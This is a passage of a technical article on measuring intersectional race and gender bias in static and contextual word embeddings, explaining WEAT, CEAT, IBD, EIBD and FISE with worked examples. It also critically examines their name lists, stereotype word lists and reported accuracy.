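# Measuring intersectional bias in contextual word embeddings with distributions of effect sizes

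## Word association tests, contextual embeddings and intersectional bias

Language models represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings. Researchers can compare these lists to measure how strongly a model links a group of people with a trait. The first tests of this kind used models that gave each word one fixed list. Newer models compute a new list for every sentence in which the word occurs, so the same test on the same words gives many results. Measuring intersectional bias in these contextual embeddings also requires accounting for groups that belong to two categories at once, such as African American women, because stereotypes about them do not necessarily follow from stereotypes about African Americans and stereotypes about women.

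### Words as vectors

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A training program builds the vectors from text, giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. One version of GloVe, a widely used embedding from 2014, has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million word forms and was trained on 840 billion words of web text. The useful information is in how a vector's direction compares with the directions of other vectors, since a single number in the list has no obvious meaning.

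The usual measure of that comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

To compute the cosine similarity of two vectors, one multiplies them number by number, adds up the products and divides by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) point out in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* that cosine similarity is an imperfect stand-in for similarity of meaning. Many words have several senses, and a similarity of 0.3 between two words means little in isolation. Bias tests therefore compare sets of words.

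### From reaction times to vectors

The layout of these tests comes from psychology. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task in which the speed of a person's answers serves as the measure of association. It has five steps:

1. The participant sorts names with two keys, for example left for African American names and right for European American names.
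2. The participant sorts pleasant and unpleasant words with the same two keys.
3. The two tasks alternate, so that African American names share a key with pleasant words.
4. The participant relearns the name task with the keys swapped.
5. The tasks alternate again, and now European American names share a key with pleasant words.

If a person is consistently faster in one of the combined tasks, this counts as a sign that the paired categories are linked in memory. In the first experiment, 32 students sorted flowers and insects, and they were on average 167 milliseconds faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words. Across this test and a similar one with musical instruments and weapons, the effect averaged 223 milliseconds when the easier combination came first and 129 milliseconds when it came second. Psychologists still dispute how much such delays reveal about a person's attitudes.

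Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, applied the IAT's design to GloVe embeddings. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) kept the IAT's word lists, apart from some rare names, and replaced response time with cosine similarity, on the assumption that closeness in the vector space is analogous to a quick response. The journal version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, appeared in 2017.

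### The formulas, with a small example

WEAT needs four sets of words. Two sets of target words, X and Y, stand for the groups under comparison and have the same size; they might be male and female names. Two sets of attribute words, A and B, stand for the traits, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

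A positive score means that the word lies closer to A than to B. The effect size then compares the two groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

In an example from Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, the word "he" has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to the two words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 to the two words in B, so its score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. "Man" scores 0.3, "woman" −0.6 and "she" −0.3. The male words average 0.4 and the female words −0.45, a difference of 0.85. The population standard deviation of the four scores (dividing the squared deviations by four) is 0.444, so d is 0.85 / 0.444 = 1.92. With the sample standard deviation (dividing by three), the denominator rises to 0.512 and d falls to 1.66.

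Software packages differ in which standard deviation they compute by default, so a reported d is hard to check unless the paper specifies the version used. The difference between versions shrinks as the word lists grow, and is about 3 percent with 16 target words.

For significance, WEAT relies on a permutation test. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y:

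S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s over X − sum of s over Y

One then pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger value than the real grouping did:

p = Pr[ S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B) ]

A small p means that few arbitrary groupings of the same words would separate the scores so well. The toy case has only six possible splits. The observed split gives S = 1.7 and no other split gives a larger value, so the formula as written returns p = 0. Many analysts also count the observed split, which makes p one in six, or 0.17. The result is then far from significant, even though the effect size is close to the maximum. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) gives the same warning in general terms, that a large d does not guarantee a small p. With eight names on each side there are 12,870 splits, and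 p can fall below 0.0001.

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels come from comparisons of people, where the denominator is usually the spread within the groups. WEAT's denominator is the spread of all the scores, which includes the gap between the groups, so d cannot exceed 2 with the population formula. This changes lower values only slightly, with a conventional 0.8 becoming about 0.74, but it compresses higher values, so a conventional 4 becomes 1.79.

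The labels also don't measure absolute distance. If all four toy scores were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.92. A "large" effect means that the gap between the two lists of names is large relative to the spread of their scores, but the differences in cosine similarity can still be very small.

### What the first results showed, and what "bias" means

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found the expected association in every test they reported. The table compares some of their GloVe results with human results they took from the IAT literature. In the last row, the gendered words are the attributes and the school subjects are the targets.

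| Target words | Attribute words | d in people (IAT) | d in GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics / arts words | Male / female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |

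The effect sizes in the two columns agree in direction, but their magnitudes are not comparable. In the IAT, the variation comes from people and their responses, while in WEAT the "subjects" are words, and the calculation does not account for differences among the writers of the web text. The career result therefore does not mean that GloVe is two and a half times as biased as the IAT's 38,797 participants.

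Researchers have also questioned the scores themselves. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to the significance calculation because it treats averages as if they were raw data points. When they simulated data with no built-in bias, such methods easily gave results similar to the published ones. These objections make any single d less trustworthy, but they cast less doubt on the broad pattern, since the same associations appeared in a second embedding, trained by a different method on news text.

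Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" in the machine-learning sense of prior information of any kind, and keep "prejudice" for biases that do harm. The preference for flowers over insects, for example, is a harmless bias. Other associations reflect facts about the world. Across 50 occupation words, the strength of the association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. The formula for d does not distinguish between a harmless regularity, an accurate record of an unequal labour market and a slur, so people have to make that judgment from knowledge of the society in question.

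From here on, "bias" means a measured association between a group and a trait in a model's vectors. Such an association is not itself a harm or a decision, but the 2016 draft suggests how it might lead to one. In an earlier field experiment, researchers sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name, and applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview. Most of those names occurred often enough in GloVe to test, and they gave an effect size (d) of 1.50 for pleasantness. The parallel is striking, but the hiring did not involve embeddings. The association can do damage only if someone builds the vectors into a working system. The draft gives the example of a deliberately crude program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words. It would give a review a lower score for mentioning a character with an African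 American name.

### One name, many vectors

GloVe is a static embedding: each word has one vector, whatever the sentence. Take the name Donna, which is on WEAT's list of female names, in two sentences:

- The board appointed Donna as treasurer.
- The twins waited at the school gate for Donna.

In GloVe, Donna has the same 300-number vector in both sentences, so its association score is the same too. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, passes the whole sentence through a series of layers, and the values at the name's position in the last layer serve as the vector for Donna in that sentence. This vector is called a contextual embedding. The two sentences therefore give two vectors and two scores on the career and family test. The vector from the boardroom sentence might be closer to the career words, but this isn't guaranteed. In OpenAI's GPT-2, which processes text from left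 to right, only the words before the name can affect its vector, so the two vectors would be identical if both sentences began with "Donna".

The vectors of attribute words also change with context. "Executive" has one vector in a sentence about a junior executive and another in a sentence about an executive order. Every term in the formula for s therefore depends on the choice of sentence, and a different choice can change d considerably. In the toy case, if another sentence lowered the score of "he" from 0.5 to −0.4 and the other three scores stayed the same, the effect size would drop from 1.92 to 1.19.

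Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, calculate how quickly the number of ways to choose a sentence for each word grows. A small test with five words in each of the four sets has 20 words. If each word occurs in just two sentences, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, each with its own effect size d. The smallest standard WEAT has 32 words, so two sentences per word would give more than four billion combinations. A common name occurs in thousands of sentences in any large collection of text.

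No one can compute all of these values, so Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws a random sample of the combinations and measures the distribution of the resulting values of d. Asking whether a model is biased on a given test then means asking how large the effect is on average, how much it varies from one set of sentences to the next, and how often it changes sign.

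### Discrimination at the intersection

The word "intersectional" comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) examined how American courts had handled Black women's employment claims and argued that the courts recognised discrimination along only one axis at a time.

The clearest case is DeGraffenreid v General Motors. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and it laid off all those hired after 1970 when it cut jobs by seniority. Five Black women sued. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women before 1964, but those women were white, so the court was judging sex discrimination against all women by the experience of white women. It also dismissed the race claim and suggested merging it with another race case against the company. It refused to let the plaintiffs combine the two grounds because that would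 create a new protected class.

By contrast, the court in Moore v Hughes Helicopters would not let the plaintiff represent all female employees, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, who were few in number and held between 0 and 2.2 percent of the first-level supervisory posts over the period in dispute. In Payne v Travenol, Black women who proved racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant could not extend the remedy to Black men.

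Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one direction or several at once may cause an accident. A Black woman may face the discrimination that white women face, the kind that Black men face, or both. Crenshaw writes that the discrimination is sometimes "not the sum of race and sex discrimination" and affects Black women as Black women.

Crenshaw's argument is about courts and remedies and is not evidence about word vectors, but it describes a mistake that a test designer can easily repeat. WEAT's career test represents women with the names Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna. None of these names appears on the 2016 draft's lists of African American names, and Sarah is on one of its European American lists. The race tests pool men's and women's names. A researcher could run both kinds of test, find a gender effect and a race effect, and still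 have no measurement of how the model represents African American women. Adding the two effects would assume that bias against African American women is the sum of racial and gender bias, which Crenshaw disputes.

### Stereotypes that belong to no wider group

Crenshaw's evidence came from court records. In *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013), the psychologists Ghavami and Peplau examined whether stereotypes follow the same pattern. They asked American undergraduates to list attributes of various groups in their own words. Some students described an ethnic group with no gender specified (Asian American, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern or white people), some described just "men" or "women", and others described a combination such as Black men or Latina women. Free listing suits this purpose because a fixed questionnaire covers only the traits its designers thought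 of.

Students listed traits for the combined groups that they had not listed for any group defined by ethnicity alone or gender alone. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes*, they described Middle Eastern women as quiet, family oriented and housewives, but used none of these words for Middle Eastern people in general or for Middle Eastern men. Guo and Caliskan give "hair weaves" as another example, a stereotype about African American women but not about African Americans or women in general. They call such associations emergent.

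Students also treated one subgroup as the default for each wider category. Of the 15 attributes they listed most often for Black men, 12 were also among the top 15 for Black people, compared with only five of the 15 for Black women. The list for "women" most resembled the one for white women. General Motors had won its case because white women were likewise taken to represent all women.

Context also affects these judgments in people. The W. W. Norton chapter cites work by Petsko and Bodenhausen (2020) on which stereotype is most prominent when a person belongs to several groups. Observers may see a South Asian woman mainly as South Asian when she is among other women, and mainly as a woman when she is among South Asian men. This gives some reason to expect a name's associations to change with the sentence around it, though a model's vectors come from patterns in text and may not match human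 perception.

Guo and Caliskan later used the students' lists as an answer key for two procedures that search an embedding for intersectional traits. But the lists record what American undergraduates wrote down around 2013, and a trait can be missing from the list for "women" just because too few students thought of it. Whether a trait counts as emergent therefore depends partly on how many people the researchers asked and how common an answer had to be to make the list.

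## Choosing the names and the attribute words

An association test represents groups and traits only through lists of words. If the lists are poor, the score can be misleading even when every later calculation is correct. For tests at the intersection of race and gender, researchers have mostly used given names for the groups and stereotype words from surveys for the traits.

### Why given names stand for groups

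Psychologists used given names in the race version of the IAT because most people can infer something about a person's ethnicity and gender from a familiar name. An intersectional test needs words that signal both. "Latoya" is also a single word with its own vector in GloVe, whereas "African American woman" is three words and has no single vector. One-word labels such as "black" and "white" are ambiguous because they also name colours.

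Guo and Caliskan cross three ethnic categories with two genders and use 12 names for each of the six groups.

| Group | Names |
|---|---|
| African American women | Aisha, Keisha, Lakisha, Latisha, Latoya, Malika, Nichelle, Shereen, Tamika, Tanisha, Yolanda, Yvette |
| African American men | Alonzo, Alphonse, Hakim, Jamal, Jamel, Jerome, Leroy, Lionel, Marcellus, Terrence, Tyrone, Wardell |
| European American women | Carrie, Colleen, Ellen, Emily, Heather, Katie, Megan, Melanie, Nancy, Rachel, Sarah, Stephanie |
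| European American men | Andrew, Brad, Frank, Geoffrey, Jack, Jonathan, Josh, Matthew, Neil, Peter, Roger, Stephen |
| Mexican American women | Adriana, Alejandra, Alma, Brenda, Carolina, Iliana, Karina, Liset, Maria, Mayra, Sonia, Yesenia |
| Mexican American men | Alberto, Alejandro, Alfredo, Antonio, César, Jesús, José, Juan, Miguel, Pedro, Rigoberto, Rogelio |

The African American and European American names come from WEAT, and originally from the first IAT of 1998. Guo and Caliskan took the Mexican American names from Parada's *Ethnolinguistic and Gender Aspects of Latino Naming in Chicago* (2016). They ran the names through three gender-checking tools and kept only those that all three assigned to the same gender.

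Parada studied how Latino families name their children, using the names of 386 students at a large public university in Chicago who took a Spanish course for heritage speakers between 2005 and 2007. All were second-generation, meaning they were born in the United States to an immigrant parent or arrived before the age of six. Students of Mexican origin had 84 percent of the names, and the rest belonged to students with Guatemalan, Puerto Rican, Ecuadorian, Colombian or mixed backgrounds. The tests use "Mexican American" as shorthand for this group, which is narrower than the Mexican American population and includes some people outside it.

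### What else a name signals

Parada scored every name on a five-point scale, from names with no Latino counterpart (Tiffany, Brian) to names with no Anglo counterpart (Luz, Jesús). Anglo names made up 16 percent of names among students who had immigrated, 31 percent in the second generation and 45 percent in the third. Most of the names on the Mexican American lists are recognisably Latino because they have to signal the group. The lists therefore leave out Mexican American women named Jennifer and men named Brian, whose families may have been in the country longer.

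The omission probably affects women more than men. Sue and Telles (2007), in *Assimilation and Gender in Naming*, studied the names that Hispanic parents in Los Angeles County gave children born in 1995. Immigrant couples tended to give their sons Spanish names but often gave their daughters English ones. A list of Spanish names for women therefore covers a more selected group than a list for men, and a difference between the two lists may partly reflect assimilation.

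Names also carry information about social class. Parada cites research linking ethnic names to social status and to housing discrimination, and recounts the case of a mother from Mexico who renamed her youngest son from Idelbrando to Tommy on his first day of school because her older sons, Antonio and Nicolás, had faced stereotypes about their names. If a model places Lakisha closer to unpleasant words than it places Emily, the names alone are not enough to tell whether the cause is what people write about African American women, what they write about poor people, or both.

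Names may also signal age. One of the standard tests that Guo and Caliskan repeat relies on this, comparing young people's names with old people's names on pleasantness. If the names on one ethnic list were fashionable a generation earlier than those on another, the ethnic comparison would also be an age comparison. Region may matter too. Parada found that Latino families in Chicago, Los Angeles and Texas had similar naming preferences overall, with hints of local differences in the popularity of individual names.

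The name Carolina also appears in the names of two American states, and GloVe has one vector for all its uses. Liset appears in the Chicago records in three spellings (Liset, Lisette and Lizette), but the test uses only one. Less common spellings occur in less text, and rarity by itself can distort a name's vector. A researcher can reduce these problems by matching the lists for frequency and typical year of birth, and by repeating the test with other names, since any 12 names are a small sample.

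The answer key uses stereotypes from students who described only men and women, and the gender-checking step removes any name on which the tools disagree. The results therefore cover only men and women with clearly gendered names and exclude nonbinary people. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge this limit and hope to replace the two gender categories with continuous values in future work.

Names are of little use for some groups. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) point out that names generally do not reveal sexual orientation, religion, body weight, disability or age. Including age is hard to reconcile with the age test above. Their method uses group labels such as "rich" and "woman" instead of names.

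### Searching for attribute words

Finding the trait words is harder, because the IAT literature supplied WEAT with words for pleasantness, careers and families, but very few for stereotypes about intersectional groups. Guo and Caliskan introduced Intersectional Bias Detection (IBD) alongside CEAT. IBD uses GloVe vectors to pick such words from a list of candidates.

IBD reverses the roles in the WEAT formula. It scores a trait word w against the names of two groups, A and B:

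e(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all names x in A and B

The numerator is the earlier association score s, with names in place of the attribute words. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives an effect size for a single word. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had used the same formula to compare occupation words with employment statistics.

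For African American women, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a candidate word and compute e with African American women's names as A and the names of one other group as B.
2. Repeat this with each of the other groups as B. With six groups in total, there are five comparisons.
3. Count the word as detected in a comparison if e is above a threshold t.
4. Keep every word detected in at least one comparison.

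The last step makes IBD permissive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.8 and "motherly" scores 1.1 against African American men, 1.2 against European American men and 0.1 against European American women. The word would pass even though it is associated with women in general. IBD's list can therefore include stereotypes about women or African Americans in general, as well as any that are specific to African American women.

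Emergent Intersectional Bias Detection (EIBD) tries to isolate the attributes specific to the intersectional group. It starts from IBD's list and computes two more kinds of score for each word, one comparing women's names with men's and the other comparing African American names with those of the other ethnic groups. It then removes any word that scores above the threshold on either. The remaining words should be the emergent attributes.

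The students' answers in *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* show which words EIBD should keep and which it should remove. Guo and Caliskan list 14 stereotype words for African American women, many of them insulting. EIBD should remove "athletic", "ghetto", "loud" and "unrefined", which are also on the list for African Americans, and keep "confident", "overweight" and "unfeminine", which are on neither that list nor the list for women. For Mexican American women, it should remove "attractive", which is on the list for women, and "hardworker", which is on the list for Mexican Americans, but keep "feisty" and "maids".

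This answer key counts a word as "emergent" for a group if it is absent from the lists for the two wider groups, so the word need not be unique to that group. "Darkskinned" counts as emergent for both African American women and African American men because it appears on both of their lists but not on the one for African Americans. Yet people who hold this stereotype of Black women and Black men surely hold it of Black people in general. The key also omits "unintelligent" from the emergent list for African American women, although the word is on neither of the wider lists as printed.

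### A formula that removes nothing

The formal definition of EIBD in the paper's appendix does not match the description in words. Let I be the list from IBD, R the words in I that go with African Americans in general, and G the words in I that go with women in general. The description amounts to:

emergent words = I − (R ∪ G)

The printed formula, in simplified form, is:

emergent words = (I − R) ∪ (I − G)

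Suppose the set I consists of four of the published words: "athletic", "loud", "overweight" and "unfeminine". According to the students' lists, R contains "athletic" and "loud", and G is empty. Under the description, "overweight" and "unfeminine" remain. The printed formula takes the union of I − R, which is those same two words, and I − G, which is all four, so it keeps all four. It would remove a word only if the word were in both R and G.

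As written, the full version does not remove even those words, because its indices run over every category and so include a comparison of African Americans with themselves. That comparison always scores zero, so it removes no words and the union contains all of I. Replacing the unions between the differences with intersections fixes this.

The error is probably in the notation, since the description in the main text and the emergent lists in the appendix are both based on removing words. But the reported accuracy depends on which rule the code applied. Guo and Caliskan have made their code public, and anyone reusing EIBD should check the rule there before comparing results.

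### How accurate the two procedures are

Guo and Caliskan tested both procedures on 98 words. Most were traits from the students' lists for the various groups, and 25 were insects, included as words that belong to no group. For each task they drew a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The true positive rate is the share of a group's listed words that the procedure flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all the other words that it flags. They chose the threshold where the gap between the two rates was largest and reported the accuracy there, which is the share of the 98 words that the procedure sorted correctly.

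| Task | Listed words | Reported accuracy | Stated chance rate | Accuracy of always answering "not associated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, African American women | 14 | 81.6% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| IBD, Mexican American women | 13 | 82.7% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| EIBD, African American women | 9 | 84.7% | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| EIBD, Mexican American women | 6 | 65.3% | 6.1% | 93.9% |

The accuracies and the stated chance rates measure different things, so comparing them makes the accuracies look better than they are. The chance rate of 14.3 percent, for example, is the probability that a word drawn at random is on the list for African American women, which contains 14 of the 98 words. Accuracy also counts the words that the procedure correctly leaves out. Answering "not associated" for all 98 words would be right 84 times, or 85.7 percent of the time, and all four reported accuracies are lower than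 this. For emergent stereotypes about Mexican American women, EIBD made 34 errors, while answering "not associated" every time would have produced six.

It is fairer to compare the chance rate with the share of flagged words that were correct. The paper does not give this share, but the accuracies set an upper limit on it. IBD made 18 errors for African American women. In the best case, it found all 14 listed words and all 18 errors were false alarms, so 14 of the 32 flagged words (44 percent) were correct. The same calculation gives at most 43 percent for IBD on Mexican American women, 38 percent for EIBD on African American women and 15 percent for EIBD on Mexican American women. The procedures may do two to four times better than random selection, but most of the words they flag are wrong.

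Because so few words are listed, accuracy is a poor measure of how well or how badly a procedure works. An empty list has high accuracy even though it finds no stereotypes. The ROC curves are more reliable because the imbalance between listed and unlisted words does not affect them. At the chosen thresholds, each procedure flagged a larger share of the listed words than of the others, so the GloVe vectors do contain some information about the students' stereotypes.

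It is uncertain how much information the method provides, because Guo and Caliskan chose the thresholds on the same 98 words that they used for the evaluation. The marked points on the curves are therefore the most favourable ones, and performance on new words would probably be worse. The samples are also very small. With six listed words, one more correct answer raises the true positive rate by 17 percentage points. A cleaner evaluation would set the threshold on some of the words and report results on the rest. It would also leave out the insects, since the practical difficulty is telling one group's stereotypes from another's.

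Searching a whole vocabulary would be much harder. Even with a false positive rate of 5 percent, the search would wrongly flag about 110,000 of GloVe's 2.2 million word forms. Guo and Caliskan recognise that people would need to judge the results, and they warn that someone could use the retrieved words to write offensive material or propaganda.

### Where the test words actually came from

Guo and Caliskan then use intersectional attribute words in four contextual tests, I1 to I4. They describe these tests as built with IBD and EIBD, but the printed word lists match the students' answers, apart from words removed for overlap or to make the lists the same length.

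In test I1, the attributes for African American women are the students' 14 words without "assertive", which the students had also listed for European American men. The opposing list for European American men also omits "assertive", as well as "educated", from its original 15 words, so each list has 13. Test I2 uses the emergent words for African American women without "assertive". Test I3 uses the words for Mexican American women without "attractive", and test I4 uses all six of their emergent words.

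IBD made 18 errors for African American women, meaning that its selection disagreed with the students' list on 18 of the 98 words. The four tests do not use the output of the word-finding procedures, so their results are unaffected by those procedures' mistakes. For the same reason, the results are not evidence that an automatic search can replace a survey.

Other researchers reused these lists as "ground truth" for intersectional stereotypes in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022), which is about removing bias from static embeddings. Their list for African American women has the same 13 words as test I1. It also omits "assertive", even though Guo and Caliskan had dropped that word only because it did not suit a comparison with European American men.

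The lists also differ in pleasantness. The words for African American women in test I1 include "unintelligent", "unrefined" and "loud", while those for European American men include "intelligent", "successful" and "attractive", though the men's list also has "racist", "sexist" and "arrogant", and the women's has "confident". A model that placed African American women's names closer to unpleasant words in general could therefore get a positive d on this test without learning any of the specific stereotypes. Running the ordinary pleasantness test on the same names helps show how much of the effect comes from this general association.

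### Steering a result by choosing words

The choice of attribute words can reverse a result. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, compared "door" with "curtain" in a static embedding. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". The effect size was 2.0 in both cases, so an analyst could have supported either conclusion by choosing the attribute words.

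The extreme effect sizes follow from the formula. With one target word on each side, there are only two association scores, s₁ and s₂. The population standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so:

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

The size of the difference cancels out of d. In one comparison of "dog" and "cat", d is 2.0 even though the scores differ by only 0.001.

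Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the two opposite results for "door" as highly significant, with p = 0. That part of the argument is weaker because, as in the toy case for WEAT, p is zero only because the formula leaves out the observed split. If the formula includes it, two target words can never give a p below 0.5. The example shows that target lists of one word each are useless as a test, whatever the attribute words are.

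The reversal itself is more worrying, because "masculine" and "man" seem like reasonable substitutes for each other. Longer lists reduce the influence of any one word, but they do not help if all the words share a peculiarity such as low frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, for GloVe and a similar type of embedding, a neutral word gets a score of zero from a pair of attribute words only if the two are equally common in the training text. "Man" and "woman" nearly meet this condition, but "bigbutt" and "rich", which are on opposing lists in test I1, almost certainly do not.

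The best protection against choosing words to get a particular result is for someone other than the analyst to fix them in advance. WEAT's lists came from psychologists who had written them for use with people, and the intersectional tests rely on a 2013 survey. Such lists can still be unsuitable, but the analyst has had little chance to tailor them. The analyst still has some discretion when shortening the lists. When Guo and Caliskan randomly shorten the list for European American men, "racist" remains in test I2 but not I4, and "assertive" remains in I4 but not I2. Repeating the test with many random selections and reporting the range of d would show whether the selection affects the result.

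Reporting more than one number also helps. A positive d for African American women against European American men might arise because the women's names are close to the stereotype words, because the men's names are close to "successful" and "rich", or both. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) breaks the result down into three levels. The first is the usual comparison of two groups on two attribute sets, the second gives each group its own effect size, and the third gives the association between each group and each attribute set separately. Researchers can still choose words that produce the result they want, but the breakdown makes the source of a surprising overall effect size easier to find.

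Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing WEAT with a measure of how far a word's vector extends along a direction computed from ordered pairs, such as "man" and "woman". They designed it for static embeddings like GloVe, and lists of names have no natural pairs, since there is no particular reason to pair Keisha with Heather.

### Group labels in place of names

Later word-finding methods have mostly built an intersectional group's word list by combining associations with its component groups. *WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents an interactive tool that shows how strongly each word in a static embedding is associated with groups defined by race, religion, age and other categories. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) explains that the tool assigns a word to "Christian males" if it is strongly associated with both Christians and males.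 EIBD does nearly the reverse, discarding words strongly associated with either wider group. WordBias can find stereotypes that accumulate across categories, but it will miss emergent ones.

The Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction procedure (FISE) of Charlesworth and colleagues has a similar logic and a more thorough evaluation. For a static embedding it has five steps:

1. Choose a list of words to classify, such as occupations or traits, and a list of labels for each group. "Rich", for instance, comes with "wealthy", "affluent" and other synonyms, 12 in all.
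2. Compute the average cosine similarity between each word and each group's labels.
3. Subtract one group's average from that of its opposite, for example Black from White, to get the word's position on that dimension.
4. Plot the word by its positions on two dimensions, such as race and gender. The two axes divide the plot into four quadrants, one for each intersectional group.
5. Count the words in each quadrant and examine what they have in common.

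To validate FISE, Charlesworth and colleagues classified 143 occupations and compared the results with American labour statistics from 2022. In the statistics, 48 percent of the occupations fell in the quadrant for White men, compared with 59 percent in GloVe. For Black women the figures were 5 and 9 percent. The largest discrepancy was for White women, with 37 percent in the statistics and 20 percent in GloVe. A chi-squared test found no significant difference between the two distributions, but p was 0.06, so the result is only weak evidence that they agree.

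Matching individual occupations to quadrants was harder. GloVe's quadrant matched the statistics for 57 percent of occupations for gender and race, 47 percent for gender and class, and 51 percent for race and class. Charlesworth and colleagues report that none of these differs significantly from chance. Their test statistics imply a chance rate of 50 percent. That is strict for four quadrants, because the two classifications of gender and race would match for about 37 percent of occupations if they were unrelated. But assigning every occupation to White men would be correct 48 percent of the time, so 57 percent is a modest improvement. For race and class, assigning every occupation to the White and rich quadrant would be correct 53 percent of the time, more than FISE's 51 percent.

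Many of the errors were in occupations without a clear majority. FISE placed judges, accountants and bartenders among White men, but 55 to 59 percent of the people in these jobs were women. Charlesworth and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the clearest cases, such as occupations where women made up less than 30 or more than 70 percent of the workforce. Agreement rose to 69 percent for gender and race and to 70 percent for the other two pairs. Judging from the test statistics, these results rest on only about 42, 33 and 27 occupations. FISE seems able to recover strong patterns in the labour market, but its classification of any single borderline word deserves little trust.

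Charlesworth and colleagues then applied FISE to 100 personality traits, half of them very positive and half very negative. In the main GloVe embedding, 59 percent of the traits fell in the quadrant for White men and 5 percent in the quadrant for Black women. The proportions changed considerably with the model and the training text.

| Embedding | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
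|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 59% | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46% | 21% | 10% | 23% |
| fastText (another static embedding), Wikipedia | 40% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
| BERT, template sentences, first piece of each group word | 26% | 61% | 7% | 6% |
| BERT, template sentences, average of all pieces | 35% | 56% | 2% | 7% |
| BERT, group words without the template | 27% | 45% | 9% | 19% |

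White men have the most traits in all three static embeddings, and White women have the most in all three versions of BERT. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that BERT's vectors emphasise unexpected combinations of a powerful and a less powerful group, but leave the explanation to future work. The 5 percent figure for Black women varies more than the paper's summary implies. In the GloVe embedding from Wikipedia, it is 23 percent, slightly higher than the figure for White women.

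These counts also depend on where the zero point lies. If the labels for White people have higher cosine similarities with all words, nearly every trait will fall on the White side of the plot, whatever its meaning. The White labels include "American", a common word with many uses. Charlesworth and colleagues found the same general pattern with only the four most central labels for each group, which makes it less likely that one odd label produced the pattern.

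To compare the quadrants, they rescaled each dimension so that its average was zero. Among the traits for White and rich people, 78 percent were then positive, against 21 percent for Black and poor people. The difference was much smaller for race and gender, with 56 percent of traits positive for White men and 48 percent for Black women. Most of the contrast in pleasantness came from class, which is a reason to worry about names that signal class along with race.

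FISE has a more basic limitation for studying emergent stereotypes, which Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge. It measures race and gender separately and then combines them, so a trait with a strong link to Black women but no overall lean towards Black people or towards women will sit near the centre of the plot. The BERT version uses sentences that name all the categories together, such as "This is a rich Black woman". But to place a trait on the class dimension, it averages the difference between rich and poor over Black women, White women, Black men and White men, which removes anything peculiar to one group.

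Recent work on removing bias makes a similar choice. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*, represent a pair of identities by adding their vectors or by joining them end to end. Adding is convenient, but the dot product of a trait vector w with the sum of a race vector r and a gender vector g is just the sum of two separate products:

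w · (r + g) = w · r + w · g

Dividing by the vectors' lengths to get a cosine similarity only rescales this sum. A trait that is not associated with either identity alone will not be associated with the sum, so a search that uses such vectors cannot discover an emergent stereotype.

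## Sampling sentences and computing the distribution of effect sizes

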